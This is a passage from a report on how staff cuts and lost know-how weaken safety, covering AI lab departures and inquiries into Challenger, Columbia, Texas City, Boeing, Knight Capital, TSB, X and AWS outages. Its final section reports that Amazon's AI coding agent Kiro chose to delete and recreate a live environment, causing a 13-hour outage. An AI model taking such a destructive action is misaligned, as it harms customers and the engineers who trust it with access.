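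Stated reasons are also incomplete. A person may keep quiet about a dispute to protect her shares, or may give a principled reason for leaving a job that had become less attractive. Newly hired executives had taken over some of Brundage's policy research and, later, his responsibility for the economists. Meyer (2024), in *OpenAI suffers departure of yet another AI safety expert*, suggested that this might have finally led him to leave, though Brundage's post did not mention it.

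Many of those who left continued to work on AI safety. Leike and John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder, went to Anthropic, and Sutskever founded the company Safe Superintelligence. Engels went to METR. Brundage chose independent policy research. OpenAI offered him money, computing credits and early access to models, but he hesitated because accepting might compromise his independence or appear to.

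These moves hurt the former employer more than they hurt the field, because researchers keep their general skill in testing models. Their knowledge of how a particular company's training system behaves, or which of its engineers to ask about a strange result, is of little use to a rival and soon goes out of date. An evaluator such as METR can use some of that knowledge, but only if the company gives it access to the system.

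OpenAI has hired people as well as lost them. Korbak and Balesni, two of the researchers it later dismissed, joined after their 2025 paper was published, while the company's older safety teams were disappearing. In 2024 it created a safety and security committee and appointed Zico Kolter, a professor who works on AI security, to its board. It also hired experienced political and economic advisers, including Chatterji and the political operative Chris Lehane. Political advisers may help a company deal with regulators, but they cannot replace people who know how to test a model.

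Madry, who had led OpenAI's Preparedness team, returned to the company in October 2026. He had left that post in mid-2024 for one on AI reasoning, a move Obsolete described as removal from a senior safety role. He is now due to work with chief scientist Jakub Pachocki on safety and on how the pace of AI progress should affect OpenAI's strategy. He knows how the company used to assess dangerous models, but he will have to learn from current staff how it assesses Astra.

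## What did the inquiries at NASA, BP and Boeing find?

An official inquiry into a serious accident can usually question people at every level and obtain the kind of internal records that outsiders lack in the AI cases. It can then establish who took part in a decision, who was absent and what the absent people knew. Inquiries did this at NASA, BP and Boeing, though some linked the accident to staffing much more firmly than others.

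### Challenger and the silent safety staff

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven crew members. Hot gas had leaked past the rubber O-rings meant to seal a joint in one of its solid rocket boosters. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident (the Rogers Commission) noticed that, after many hours of testimony, no witness had mentioned NASA's safety staff. On the evening before the launch, NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center and the booster's manufacturer, Morton Thiokol, held a teleconference about whether it was too cold to fly. Nobody thought to invite a safety representative, and there was none on the team that made the key decisions during the countdown.

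NASA declared the shuttle "operational" in 1982, after four test flights. Several safety offices then lost staff or were reorganised, apparently because managers expected routine flights to need less checking. The Commission thought more flights needed more checking, because they produced more faults to track. It gave no figure for the losses at Marshall, which it described only as "net attrition". At headquarters, the Chief Engineer was responsible for safety, reliability and quality across the agency and had a staff of 20. One of them spent 25 per cent of their time on the shuttle's reliability and quality, and another spent 10 per cent.

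The safety staff who remained had little independence. At Marshall, they reported to the director who oversaw development of the shuttle's hardware. At the Kennedy Space Center, they reported to the supervisors responsible for preparing the shuttle for launch.

They also missed a pattern in their records. In the shuttle's first nine flights, engineers found one case of hot gas damaging or passing an O-ring in the type of joint that later failed. From the tenth flight to the twenty-fifth, which was Challenger's last, more than half had such a problem, including at least eight of the 15 flights before the accident. Marshall's director of reliability and quality told the Commission that, once assembled, "the data just jumps off the page at you." If the risk had stayed at one flight in nine, the chance of eight or more problem flights in 15 would have been about 1 in 14,000. Nine flights are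 too few to measure the original risk well, but anyone who listed the flights in order would have seen a change.

A trend analysis might also have led to the cause. Around the time the damage became frequent, NASA doubled the air pressure it used to test the joints for leaks. The higher pressure sometimes blew holes through the putty that shielded the O-rings from hot gas. NASA's head of space flight, Jesse Moore, heard in a 1985 review that higher pressure would reduce the damage. By then NASA had used the higher pressure on four joints of another type, in the booster nozzles, and all four had eroded.

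A safety director at NASA, as well as managers, helped weaken the safety function. In 1983 NASA stopped requiring its centres to report flight safety problems and trends to the shuttle programme's managers. The director of safety at the Johnson Space Center had proposed the change, and later explained that he had wanted to streamline the system.

The Rogers Commission found that the fall in safety staff at Marshall had "adversely affected mission safety", and that the accident "might have been avoided" if the safety programme had worked properly. It could not say how many more people would have been enough. Engineers at Morton Thiokol argued against the launch the evening before, but their managers overruled them. An extra analyst at Marshall who spotted the trend would therefore also have needed the authority to make others act on it.

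### How a fault comes to seem normal

Many people at NASA and Morton Thiokol knew about the O-ring damage and still approved the flights. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan explained this as the normalisation of deviance. Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study of the ‘Normalization of Deviance’* defines it as the process by which departures from norms, such as safety rules, become ingrained in an organisation. Pressure to produce, poor communication and workplace culture all contribute to it.

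The process can occur without anyone breaking a rule. According to Astronomy's *Looking back at the space shuttle Challenger disaster*, Vaughan found that NASA followed every procedure. Engineers found and fixed a problem with the O-rings, then found and fixed new problems, until they regarded such failures as routine. For each decision, NASA compared the latest damage with what it had accepted last time, and each safe return made the comparison look sound.

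Early in 1985 a review predicted that hot gas would erode no more than 0.070 inches of the main O-ring in a nozzle joint and 0.004 inches of the backup. On a flight that spring, it eroded 0.171 inches of the main ring, about two and a half times the predicted maximum, and 0.032 inches of the backup, eight times the maximum. Marshall then placed a "launch constraint" on the next six flights, a formal notice that a problem is serious enough to justify not launching. The Rogers Commission found that Marshall did not tell the programme's managers elsewhere, and the flights went ahead.

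Vaughan's explanation implies that a larger safety team might approve the same flights. Safety staff who attend the same reviews as the engineers, and hear the same reasons for accepting a fault, may come to accept it too. It would help more to have someone who compares each result with the original design requirement instead of the previous flight, and whose job doesn't depend on the programme.

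### Columbia and the engineers who did not move

On 1 February 2003, the shuttle Columbia broke up on its return to Earth, killing its crew of seven. A piece of insulating foam had come off the fuel tank during launch and damaged the left wing. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) concluded that NASA's organisation had as much to do with the accident as the foam.

The shuttle budget had lost about 40 per cent of its purchasing power in a decade, and NASA saved money mainly by employing fewer people. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board published these numbers for everyone who worked on the shuttle, not only safety staff. The percentages are calculated from them.

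| | 1993 | 2002 | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| NASA employees | 3,781 | 1,718 | 55% |
| of whom at headquarters | 120 | 12 | 90% |
| Contractors' employees | 26,310 | 15,744 | 40% |
| Total | 30,091 | 17,462 | 42% |

NASA had expert support for these cuts. A 1994 review by the National Academy of Public Administration found that the first round of cuts had come mainly from greater efficiency. In 1995 a committee led by Christopher Kraft, a veteran of early space flight, called the shuttle "mature and reliable" and recommended a smaller safety and quality organisation, "without reducing safety". NASA's outside safety panel replied that calling the shuttle mature "smacks of a complacency which may lead to serious mishaps". But a year later the same panel found that streamlining had not created unacceptable risks.

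In 1996 NASA transferred much of the shuttle's operation to a single contractor, United Space Alliance. Experienced NASA engineers changed jobs, and less experienced ones had to monitor the contractor. Bryan O'Connor, who ran the shuttle programme at headquarters, resigned that year because he thought it was unsafe to return to the management structure used before Challenger. The director of Kennedy Space Center threatened to resign over cuts to safety staff. By 2000 NASA had concluded that the cuts had gone too far, and it started hiring again.

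The safety organisation also depended on the shuttle programme for money. Programmes bought safety services from the safety office at each NASA centre, so a programme's budget affected how much checking it received. At Johnson, one manager held four safety roles across the centre, the shuttle programme and headquarters, and before each launch he had to give an independent assessment of his own activities. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that safety staff attended the meetings about the foam but were "largely silent".

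The clearest loss of knowledge happened at a contractor, Boeing, whose engineers used a computer model called Crater to estimate how deeply debris would penetrate the shuttle's heat-resistant tiles. A team at Huntington Beach in California had always done this work, but Boeing was moving it to Houston, and few of the experienced engineers wanted to relocate. In October 2002 the shuttle programme predicted that the move would increase the risk to missions until the end of 2003. NASA and United Space Alliance drew up a transition plan but did not complete it, and the replacements received uneven training.

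Columbia's last flight was the first on which the Houston engineers worked without guidance from Huntington Beach. The foam was about 400 times larger than the objects the Crater model was designed for. Neither the engineers nor the programme's managers asked the old team for help, although it might have warned them not to use the model so far outside its limits. The engineers noted the difference in size at the bottom of a presentation slide, but the slide's title was about the "conservatism" of the test data, which would have reassured a manager who read only the title.

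Managers had meanwhile refused a request for pictures of the wing, so the engineers had to prove that the shuttle was in danger without the pictures that could have proved it. Better knowledge of Crater might not have been enough, because the engineers already knew they needed the pictures but had no power to get them.

A NASA study for the investigators concluded that a rescue by another shuttle, Atlantis, would have been challenging but feasible if managers had recognised the damage early in the flight. The investigators presented the Crater analysis as typical of the turbulence caused by ten years of staff cuts and management reforms, though they did not claim that the Huntington Beach team would have saved the crew.

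NASA dropped tens of thousands of government inspections when it transferred work to the contractor, but the Columbia Accident Investigation Board did not identify this as a cause of the accident. The board discussed the lost inspections in a chapter on issues that it considered potentially serious but "not directly related to the cause".

### Texas City and the missing operator

On 23 March 2005, workers at BP's refinery in Texas City, Texas, were restarting a unit that makes components for petrol. For more than three hours, operators pumped liquid into a tall tower without drawing any off, while faulty instruments gave them false readings. The tower overflowed, and flammable liquid escaped from a vent stack and ignited, causing an explosion that killed 15 people and injured 180. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007) lists insufficient staffing, tired operators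 and inadequate training among the safety failures during the restart.

After BP acquired the Texas City refinery through its merger with Amoco, its chief executive ordered refineries to cut fixed spending by 25 per cent. According to EHS Today's *Anatomy of a Tragedy*, much of the equipment at Texas City was already in disrepair. The refinery combined control rooms, which left one operator at the unit's control board instead of two, and in 2003 it gave that operator more work. A hazard review had recommended two operators at the board whenever a unit started up, but BP did not do this.

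No supervisor or technical expert with experience of the unit helped with the restart. The operators had been working 12-hour shifts every day for at least 29 days.

BP had also cut the training that might have helped them recognise the problem. Oil & Gas Journal's *Federal probe cites budget cuts for BP plant blast* reports that investigators found the refinery's central training staff had fallen from 30 people in 1997 to eight in 2004. The training budget halved between 1998 and 2004. Some of the remaining trainers had so many other duties that they did little training, and the one for this unit spent only 5 per cent of his time on it. The refinery had also left four process safety coordinator posts vacant.

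A second operator at the board would have seen the same false readings. The tower was taking in liquid and releasing none, though, so an operator with time to compare the two flows could have worked out that it was filling up. The computer display made this comparison difficult, and the operator on duty was also looking after other equipment. The case that the missing operator mattered is strong because the hazard review had already linked that post to the kind of work in progress when the accident happened.

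Staffing was not the only explanation. The tower had overfilled before. According to Process Engineering's *Cost cutting BP bosses blamed for Texas City disaster*, the investigators said spending cuts had discouraged the refinery from replacing the vent system with a flare, which burns off escaping fuel safely. A flare could have prevented the accident even with the same tired operator in charge.

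The U.S. Chemical Safety Board concluded that "organizational and safety deficiencies at all levels of the BP Corporation" had caused the explosion. It called on the regulator to make companies assess how mergers, reorganisations, job cuts and budget cuts would affect safety. BP disagreed about the role of budget cuts. In EHS Today's *CSB: Lack of OSHA Oversight Played Role in BP Blast*, a spokesperson said the company's own investigation had not identified budget decisions as a root cause. BP had an obvious interest in saying so, but the disagreement is also partly about what counts as a root cause, since a budget cut affects the control room only through decisions about staff, training and equipment.

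### Why a low injury rate can mislead

The panel that BP appointed after the explosion, chaired by the former US secretary of state James Baker, examined all five of the company's American refineries. It reported in 2007 that BP had mistaken falling injury rates for a sign of acceptable process safety.

Process safety means preventing fires, explosions and releases of dangerous substances. Personal safety concerns falls, cuts, vehicle accidents and similar injuries to individual workers. American companies usually measure it with this formula:

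injury rate = recorded injuries × 200,000 ÷ hours worked

The 200,000 hours are roughly what 100 full-time employees work in a year. Suppose a refinery has 1,500 employees who work three million hours and suffer 30 injuries, a rate of 2. Better boots and stricter driving rules cut injuries to 15, so the rate falls to 1. In the same year, managers put off repairs to several level gauges, and the chance of an explosion rises from 1 per cent a year to 4 per cent. If there is no explosion that year, which is 96 per cent likely, the annual report will show that the injury rate has halved and contain no sign of the extra danger.

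Injuries are common enough to count every month, but a refinery may go decades without a major explosion. To tell whether an explosion is becoming more likely, managers have to track warning signs such as leaks, failed alarms and overdue inspections, and they need staff who know which of these matter. A company that judges its safety department by the injury rate may therefore cut its process safety experts and see no change in that rate.

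Some people at Texas City did see the danger. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board describes a 2002 study that warned of a major incident at the site. The Board also found that process safety got worse in 2004. The refinery's list of key risks for 2005 included the words "Texas City kills someone".

The Baker panel's finding about injury rates explains why BP's leaders were too confident. It doesn't explain why the tower overflowed, because the panel did not try to establish the cause of the explosion. The panel also found problems at all five refineries, though the explosion happened at only one of them.

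### MCAS and knowledge in separate places

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, one in Indonesia in October 2018 and the other in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people in total. In both crashes, a faulty sensor wrongly indicated that the aircraft's nose was too high. Flight-control software called MCAS (Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System) responded by repeatedly pushing the nose down.

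Boeing first designed MCAS to act in certain high-speed manoeuvres, where it could move the horizontal tail by up to 0.6 degrees at a time. Boeing later extended it to low speeds and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees. Each change might have seemed reasonable to the engineers who made it. But to see the danger, someone had to combine the facts that MCAS relied on one sensor at a time, could act repeatedly, could now move the tail much further each time, and was unknown to pilots.

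In the Joint Authorities Technical Review (2019), experts from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities examined how the FAA had certified the software. The review found that Boeing had not presented MCAS to the regulator as a complete function. Separate groups had received fragments of information about it, which made its overall effect hard to recognise. The FAA staff who decided what pilots had to learn did not know how far Boeing had extended MCAS when they agreed that the manuals need not mention it.

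The FAA also lets a manufacturer's employees do some certification work on its behalf. These employees know the aircraft far better than most government inspectors could, which is the main argument for the arrangement. But to hold up approval, they have to challenge the company that pays them. The review found signs that Boeing had put undue pressure on some of them. It also found that the FAA office responsible for Boeing had too few experienced specialists.

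In September 2020 the House Transportation Committee published a harsher account, written by the staff of its Democratic majority. It described a 2012 simulator test in which a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to an unexpected MCAS activation and judged the result catastrophic. Boeing employees who represented the FAA knew about the test, but the company did not tell the agency itself. The committee blamed the crashes on faulty assumptions by Boeing's engineers, a lack of openness by its managers and grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA.

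The technical review describes knowledge that had scattered, and the committee describes both scattered knowledge and knowledge that people withheld. These problems need different remedies, because a team that examines the whole aircraft can put scattered facts together but can do little with test results that nobody shows it. Neither inquiry treated a fall in safety staff numbers as the main problem. The technical review also had a narrower task than the committee, since it assessed the certification process and did not investigate the causes of the crashes.

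### The door plug and the worker on holiday

On 5 January 2024, a panel blew out of the side of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX as it climbed away from Portland, Oregon. The panel was a door plug, which fills an opening where some airlines have an extra emergency exit. Nobody died, but the hole was large enough for a person to fall through.

Workers at Boeing's factory had opened the plug the previous September to reach faulty rivets next to it. Boeing's procedure required them to create a record whenever they removed a part, and that record would have prompted an inspection once the part was back in place. Nobody created one, so no inspector checked the work, and the aircraft left the factory without the four bolts that should have held the plug.

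The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reported in 2025 that only one of the 24 people in the factory's door team had ever removed a door plug, and he was on holiday when his colleagues did the work. The team had a truck factor of one for this task, so his absence left it without an expert even though nobody had resigned. Boeing had lost experienced workers during the pandemic and then hired many new ones, which made such gaps more likely.

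However, inexperience does not fully explain the missing record, because the factory's procedure for removing parts had caused trouble for years. With a clearer procedure, even a new worker might have created a record. An experienced worker might have fitted the bolts without one, and nobody would have discovered that the procedure had failed.

The NTSB found that the probable cause was Boeing's failure to provide adequate training, guidance and oversight for its factory workers, and that the FAA's ineffective supervision contributed. This is the most direct official link between an accident and missing operational understanding in any of these cases, although investigators never established who put the plug back.

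### Fewer people, weaker authority or scattered knowledge

The inquiries found different combinations of lost people, authority and knowledge.

| Case | Fewer people | Weaker authority | Missing or scattered knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Challenger | Yes, at Marshall and headquarters | Safety staff reported to the managers they checked | Nobody analysed the O-ring trend |
| Columbia | Yes, across the whole programme | Safety staff depended on the programme's money | New engineers used Crater beyond its limits |
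| Texas City | Yes, at the control board and in training | Not a main finding about the restart | The operator did not know how full the tower was |
| MCAS | Too few experienced specialists at the FAA | Boeing employees who acted for the FAA faced pressure from Boeing | No group outside Boeing had the whole picture |
| Door plug | Experience was short, not the number of workers | Inspectors did not know there was anything to inspect | The only person who had done the job was away |

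A staffing chart would have given some warning at NASA and Texas City. It would have revealed little about MCAS or the door plug, where the posts were filled but the people in them lacked information or experience. Engineers' lack of authority mattered most in the two shuttle accidents. They had doubts before it was too late, but managers refused their requests to delay Challenger's launch and to get pictures of Columbia in orbit.

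In every case, someone already knew something important. Morton Thiokol's engineers had doubts about the cold, and the shuttle programme had predicted the risk of moving Boeing's analysts. A hazard review had recommended a second operator, a test pilot had called the MCAS fault catastrophic, and one factory worker knew about door plugs. More staff would have helped at the Texas City control board. At NASA and in the certification of MCAS, the people who understood the danger also needed a way to reach someone who was able and willing to stop the work.

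## What do failures in trading, banking and social media show?

Software can spread a mistake faster than anyone can diagnose it. Knight Capital, an American share-trading firm, lost more than $460 million in 2012 after a technician failed to update one of eight computers. In 2018 the British bank TSB moved its customers to a new computer system, and many of them could not access their accounts. Investigators did not attribute either failure to a wave of resignations. Official figures document a large cut in safety staff at the social network X, formerly Twitter, but the effects of that cut are harder to isolate.

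### Knight Capital and the code it had stopped using

In 2012 Knight Capital handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. Some of that trading went through SMARS, an automatic router that split large "parent" orders into smaller "child" orders and sent them to exchanges. The market regulator, the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), set out what went wrong in *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013).

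The router contained an old function called Power Peg, which also sent out child orders. A counter added up the shares traded and stopped Power Peg once the total reached the size of the parent order. If a customer wanted 1,000 shares and each child order was for 100, the counter would stop Power Peg after ten child orders. Without the counter, Power Peg would keep sending them.

| Date | What Knight did | Why nothing went wrong yet |
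|---|---|---|
| 2003 | Stopped using Power Peg but left its code on the servers | No order used the code |
| 2005 | Moved the counter to an earlier point in the router's sequence, without retesting Power Peg | No order used the code |
| From 27 July 2012 | Reused the setting that had switched on Power Peg to switch on a new function, but installed the new code on only seven of eight servers | Orders for the new function would not start trading until 1 August |

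The new function let Knight's customers take part in a New York Stock Exchange programme for small investors. Knight meant to delete Power Peg at the same time, so that the setting could start only the new code. The setting still started Power Peg on the server that the technician missed. No second technician checked the installation, and Knight had no written procedure that required such a check.

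On 1 August, seven servers processed the new orders correctly, while the eighth kept sending child orders for parent orders that it had already filled. In about 45 minutes, 212 parent orders led to four million trades in 154 stocks. Knight had bought about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares and sold short about $3.15 billion of others. It eventually lost an average of roughly $10 million for each minute of trading.

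### Why Knight's staff could not find the fault

Knight's staff had a warning before the market opened at 9:30. From about 8:01, an internal system sent a group of employees 97 e-mails that named the router and described the error as "Power Peg disabled". Anyone who remembered Power Peg might have wondered why a function Knight had abandoned nine years earlier was producing errors. But Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. Nobody used them to diagnose the problem later that morning either.

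When trading began, senior staff saw a large position building up in one account. The account held trades from several sources, including those that Knight's systems could not match to a customer's order, so staff could not quickly tell where the shares were coming from. Their monitoring display lagged when trading was heavy and did not show account limits, so whoever was watching had to know that this account was supposed to hold no more than $2 million. The display also could not stop the orders, because Knight had not connected it to the router.

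Knight's technology team looked for the cause while the router was still trading. In one attempted fix, the team removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working, which restored Power Peg on them. Incoming orders still carried the setting that switched Power Peg on, so the seven servers began to malfunction in the same way as the eighth. Removing the new code was a sensible response to many software faults, because undoing the latest change usually restores a version that worked.

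To choose the right remedy, the team needed to know that one server differed from the others and that the old code could still run. Even without knowing this, someone could have limited the loss by disconnecting the router and looking for the cause afterwards. The SEC found that Knight had no procedures to guide staff through a serious incident, and that staff needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system from the market.

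The SEC also thought that a simple second check of the installation, or a system that treated the 97 e-mails as alerts, could have prevented the event. It did not report that Knight had cut its technical staff, or that the people who understood Power Peg had left. Some of them probably had left after nine years, but this is an inference. The order shows that Knight lost knowledge of its own system, but not whether this happened because people left, memories faded or records were poor.

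### The certificate that Knight's chief executive signed

A US rule requires brokers with direct market access to control the risks of that access. Each year, the chief executive must certify that the firm's controls and procedures comply with the rule. Knight's chief executive signed a certificate in March 2012, less than five months before the failure. According to the SEC, it stated only that Knight had "processes" in place to comply, which is a weaker claim than saying that its controls complied.

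The SEC called this an unintentional drafting error in the certificate. It reported that the chief executive did not notice the error and mistakenly believed he was certifying compliance. Eight senior employees had signed similar statements for him that contained a similar error, and they also believed that Knight complied.

When Knight's compliance department first assessed the controls in 2011, it mostly listed existing controls and confirmed that they worked as intended. It did not consider what would happen if SMARS malfunctioned. Staff disagreed about whether some of the later reviews required them to evaluate the controls or only confirm that they existed. When the chief executive signed the certification, the written description of the controls still omitted important systems, and he knew that staff were revising it.

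Knight could also have learned from a smaller failure in October 2011, when one of its trading desks mistakenly used test data to generate live prices, which cost the firm nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that system but did not ask whether other systems could send mistaken orders for other reasons.

Knight paid $12 million to settle the case without admitting or denying the findings. The SEC (2013) said it was the first time it had enforced the rule.

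### TSB and its supplier's readiness

TSB had about 5.2 million customers and rented its main computer systems from its former owner, Lloyds. The Spanish bank Sabadell bought TSB in 2015 and planned to move it to a British version of Sabadell's own banking platform. SABIS, Sabadell's computing subsidiary, would build and run the platform.

SABIS in turn relied on 85 other suppliers. TSB had no direct contracts with them for this work, so it depended on SABIS to tell it whether they were ready. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) supervises the financial soundness of British banks. According to its *Final Notice* (2023), TSB's chief risk officer warned the board in October 2017 that the bank still could not understand the full risk of the services SABIS would provide.

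TSB also lacked documents that would have helped its staff understand the platform. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how banks treat customers, explains in its *Final Notice* (2022) that TSB did not insist on seeing the designs. TSB agreed instead to accept records of how SABIS had configured the equipment, which could not show whether SABIS had followed the designs. In February 2018 TSB decided it did not need all of those records either. The missing documents made testing more important and risked making a fault harder to repair.

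TSB's tests ran late. The bank had planned to finish one kind of test before starting the next, but to keep to its timetable it ran some in parallel and changed the scope of others. Around the end of February 2018, staff reduced a test of how the two data centres would handle digital banking when both were active. They treated this decision as purely technical and made it outside the committee that should have considered it. The FCA found that the full test would probably have revealed a configuration problem that later kept customers out of internet and mobile banking.

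Tech Monitor reports that TSB and SABIS had no separate environment for performance tests, so they used the live one, where some services were already running for customers. They had to limit their tests to protect those services.

### How the assurances reached the board

TSB's board had to decide whether the bank was ready for the move. It relied on a chain of written statements to judge whether SABIS was ready. Readers can trace these statements in the PRA's notice to Carlos Abarca, TSB's chief information officer.

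| April 2018 | Statement or decision | What the reader did not receive |
|---|---|---|
| 4–5 April | Three of SABIS's four most critical suppliers tell it that they are ready | Proof that all their preparations were complete |
| 5 April | SABIS writes to Abarca that it feels "comfortable" about the remaining tests | The suppliers' own statements, which SABIS mentioned but did not pass on |
| 10 April | The fourth supplier confirms, on the day the board meets to decide whether to give up its alternative plan with Lloyds | An updated letter from SABIS |
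| 17 April | Abarca attests that SABIS "is prepared" and that its confirmation "can be relied upon" | The letter from SABIS |
| 18 April | The board considers a 972-page memo that recommends going ahead | The letter from SABIS |

The statements about readiness became more certain as they moved up towards the board. All but one of the documents from SABIS and its suppliers listed tasks or tests still outstanding. Abarca's attestation covered SABIS's readiness in a single paragraph and did not mention this outstanding work. SABIS did complete the remaining tests mentioned in its letter on 17 April, but Abarca had not asked it for an updated confirmation. The PRA concluded that the statements partly expressed good intentions, when the board needed facts about completed work.

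Abarca had run SABIS's Spanish business before he joined TSB. He probably understood the supplier better than anyone else at the bank, but he also had the awkward job of checking his former company. Computer Weekly's *TSB neglected to assess capabilities of main IT provider* reports a related finding by Slaughter and May, the law firm TSB's board hired to investigate. Because SABIS belonged to the same group, TSB did not assess it as it would have assessed an outside company.

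Many people checked TSB's project. Its risk and internal audit departments both gave the board opinions on whether to go ahead, and outside consultants produced more than 40 reports. But few of these people could have seen how the suppliers' equipment behaved, and a larger team reading the same letters would have had the same problem. The board also did not sufficiently question the limits of some reviews.

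### What happened after TSB switched over

TSB moved its customer data successfully over the weekend of 20 to 22 April 2018. Customers then had trouble using its website and app, so they telephoned or went to a branch, where staff were also struggling with technical faults. Crowded branches and long telephone queues made the technical failure much worse.

TSB's senior executives had practised for a major incident, but the exercises assumed that the bank would fix each fault within a few days. Its incident handbooks covered only the first 48 hours. Many of the real faults took weeks to fix, and TSB did not return to normal until 10 December. It had practically no way of going back to the Lloyds system.

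TSB's board published Slaughter and May's full report in November 2019. BBC News' *TSB lacked common sense before IT meltdown, says report* states that up to 1.9 million customers were unable to bank online. Williams (2019) reports in The Independent that Slaughter and May criticised the board for not challenging executives enough and called the IT chief's assessment that the bank was ready "ill-judged".

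TSB (2019) disputed parts of the report. The bank pointed out that the board had also considered nine successful rehearsals and early transfers of services, a trial with more than 1,600 employees, and advice from outside experts. It blamed much of the disruption on differences between two data centres that were supposed to be identical. This describes the technical fault fairly, and the FCA also identified configuration as a direct cause, but it doesn't explain why nobody found the differences beforehand. The reduced test is a large part of the reason. The early transfers could not show that the remaining services would work, because the services already moved were less complex.

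TSB called in IBM after the failure, and IBM wrote in a preliminary report that it had seen no evidence of rigorous criteria for going live. Finextra's *TSB testing inadequate ahead of IT migration* reported both this and the bank's reply that IBM had produced these early hypotheses after only three days' work.

The regulators fined TSB a total of £48.65 million in December 2022, after a discount for settling, according to the Bank of England. In April 2023 the PRA fined Abarca personally £81,620 for relying on SABIS's confirmation without investigating or challenging it enough. The fine was 15 per cent of his annual income of about £777,000, reduced by 30 per cent because he settled. The PRA made no finding that he had acted dishonestly, deliberately or recklessly.

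The TSB case is therefore weak evidence about staff departures, because the bank never had enough operational understanding of the new platform in the first place. It is much stronger evidence about outsourcing. TSB later took direct control of its computer operations.

### Fewer engineers and slower responses at X

Elon Musk bought Twitter in late October 2022 and renamed it X in 2023. Australia's online safety regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, used its legal powers to ask the company how it dealt with hateful posts and how many people worked on safety. eSafety published the answers in *Basic Online Safety Expectations* (2024).

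| Staff worldwide | 27 October 2022 | 31 May 2023 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineers working on trust and safety | 279 | 55 | −80% |
| All trust and safety staff, including contractors | 4,062 | 2,849 | −30% |
| Content moderators employed by the company | 107 | 51 | −52% |
| Content moderators employed by contractors | 2,613 | 2,305 | −12% |
| Public policy staff | 68 | 15 | −78% |

Trust and safety lost 30 per cent of its staff overall but four out of five of its engineers, a difference the total alone doesn't show. Safety engineers typically build and maintain the tools that find posts that may break the rules and send them to moderators for a decision. With fewer engineers, a company can still answer complaints but may struggle to repair or improve those tools.

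The median time to respond to a user's report of hateful conduct rose from 10 to 12 hours for public posts and from 16 to 28 hours for direct messages. The delay for direct messages matters more because the company had no automatic tools to detect hateful conduct in them and relied entirely on reports. The share of reports the company upheld fell slightly, from 0.86 to 0.75 per cent, and eSafety saw no significant difference in how the company treated reports.

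X supplied these figures in response to a legal demand, and eSafety found that it had not fully complied. They show that responses slowed after the cuts, but not how much of the delay the cuts caused, because X made several other changes over the same months. It disbanded its council of outside safety advisers and restored 6,103 banned accounts, which eSafety understood to be in Australia. X had suspended 194 of these for hateful conduct, and it gave the restored accounts no extra scrutiny.

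The cuts appear to have continued. In May 2024 the European Commission, which enforces the EU's rules for large online platforms, asked X for information about them. It noted that X had reduced its moderation team by almost 20 per cent since its October 2023 transparency report, and had cut the number of EU languages covered from 11 to seven. However, X had announced in January 2024 that it planned to hire 100 moderators for a new centre in Texas.

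In *X under Musk's leadership*, Hickey and colleagues (2025) found that the weekly rate of hate speech in English-language posts was about 50 per cent higher after the purchase than in the months before it. The increase lasted until at least May 2023, so a brief surge around the takeover is an unlikely explanation. The finding does not separate the effect of losing staff from the effects of restoring accounts or of a change in who used the site.

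### Did departures cause the Amazon outage?

On 20 October 2025 a failure at Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents computing power to other companies, disrupted websites and apps around the world. Corey Quinn, a consultant who advises companies on their AWS bills, blamed the loss of experienced engineers. In *Amazon brain drain finally sent AWS down the spout*, published that day by the technology news site The Register, he cited more than 27,000 layoffs at Amazon since 2022. AWS took about 75 minutes to narrow the problem down to one service, which he thought was far too long.

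Quinn's explanation is plausible. A company can hire people who understand how internet addresses work, but newcomers will not know which obscure internal system caused trouble the last time addresses failed. This is the kind of tacit knowledge that Polanyi described. But Quinn did not identify an engineer whose departure delayed the repair, and he wrote before Amazon published its own account.

Amazon traced the failure to DynamoDB, a database that many of its other services depend on. Programs find DynamoDB through the domain name system (DNS), which works like a telephone directory for the internet. One automated program writes plans for the directory entries, and several copies of another program apply them. One copy was running unusually late and applied an old plan over a newer one. Another copy, which had just applied the newer plan, was deleting out-of-date plans and deleted the old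 one while it was in use. This left DynamoDB's directory entry empty. The automation could not repair the entry, so engineers had to do it by hand.

According to Amazon, the errors began at 11:48 p.m. Pacific time, and engineers had traced them to the directory entry by 12:38 a.m. That is 50 minutes, less than Quinn estimated from Amazon's public updates. Engineers restored the entry by 2:25 a.m., but by then the failure had overloaded a system that manages AWS's rented computers. Amazon had no established procedure for recovering from this, and some services did not return to normal until the afternoon.

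The missing procedure is the best support for Quinn's argument, because staff who know a system well are most valuable when nobody has written down what to do. But the situation was new, so even an engineer with twenty years' experience might have had no procedure for it. The timing flaw was already in the software, and Amazon did not say when its engineers introduced it or whether they still worked there. AWS also had a long outage in the same region in December 2021, before the layoffs began.

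Amazon has an obvious interest in a technical explanation. It did not discuss staffing in its account, so the account neither confirms nor refutes Quinn's claim. The technical cause is documented, but the role of departures remains a guess. Testing the claim would require finding out who understood the address system before the layoffs and who was available that night, or comparing repair times for similar faults over several years.

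### An outage after an AI agent's change

In February 2026 the Financial Times reported on another AWS failure, from December 2025. Engineers had allowed Kiro, Amazon's AI coding agent, to change a system that customers use to track their spending. The agent decided to delete and recreate the system's environment, according to the newspaper's unnamed sources, and the service was interrupted for 13 hours.

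Amazon called this user error. It said that a mistake in the access settings had given an engineer broader permissions than intended, and that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or a manual change. It also said that the failure affected only one service in one region of mainland China. Amazon is right that the permissions mattered, but the agent is still relevant, because a person with the same permissions might have hesitated before deleting a live system. Amazon later required a colleague's review before anyone could get this kind of access, which is similar to the second check that Knight had lacked.

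## How can leaders go on claiming control they have lost?

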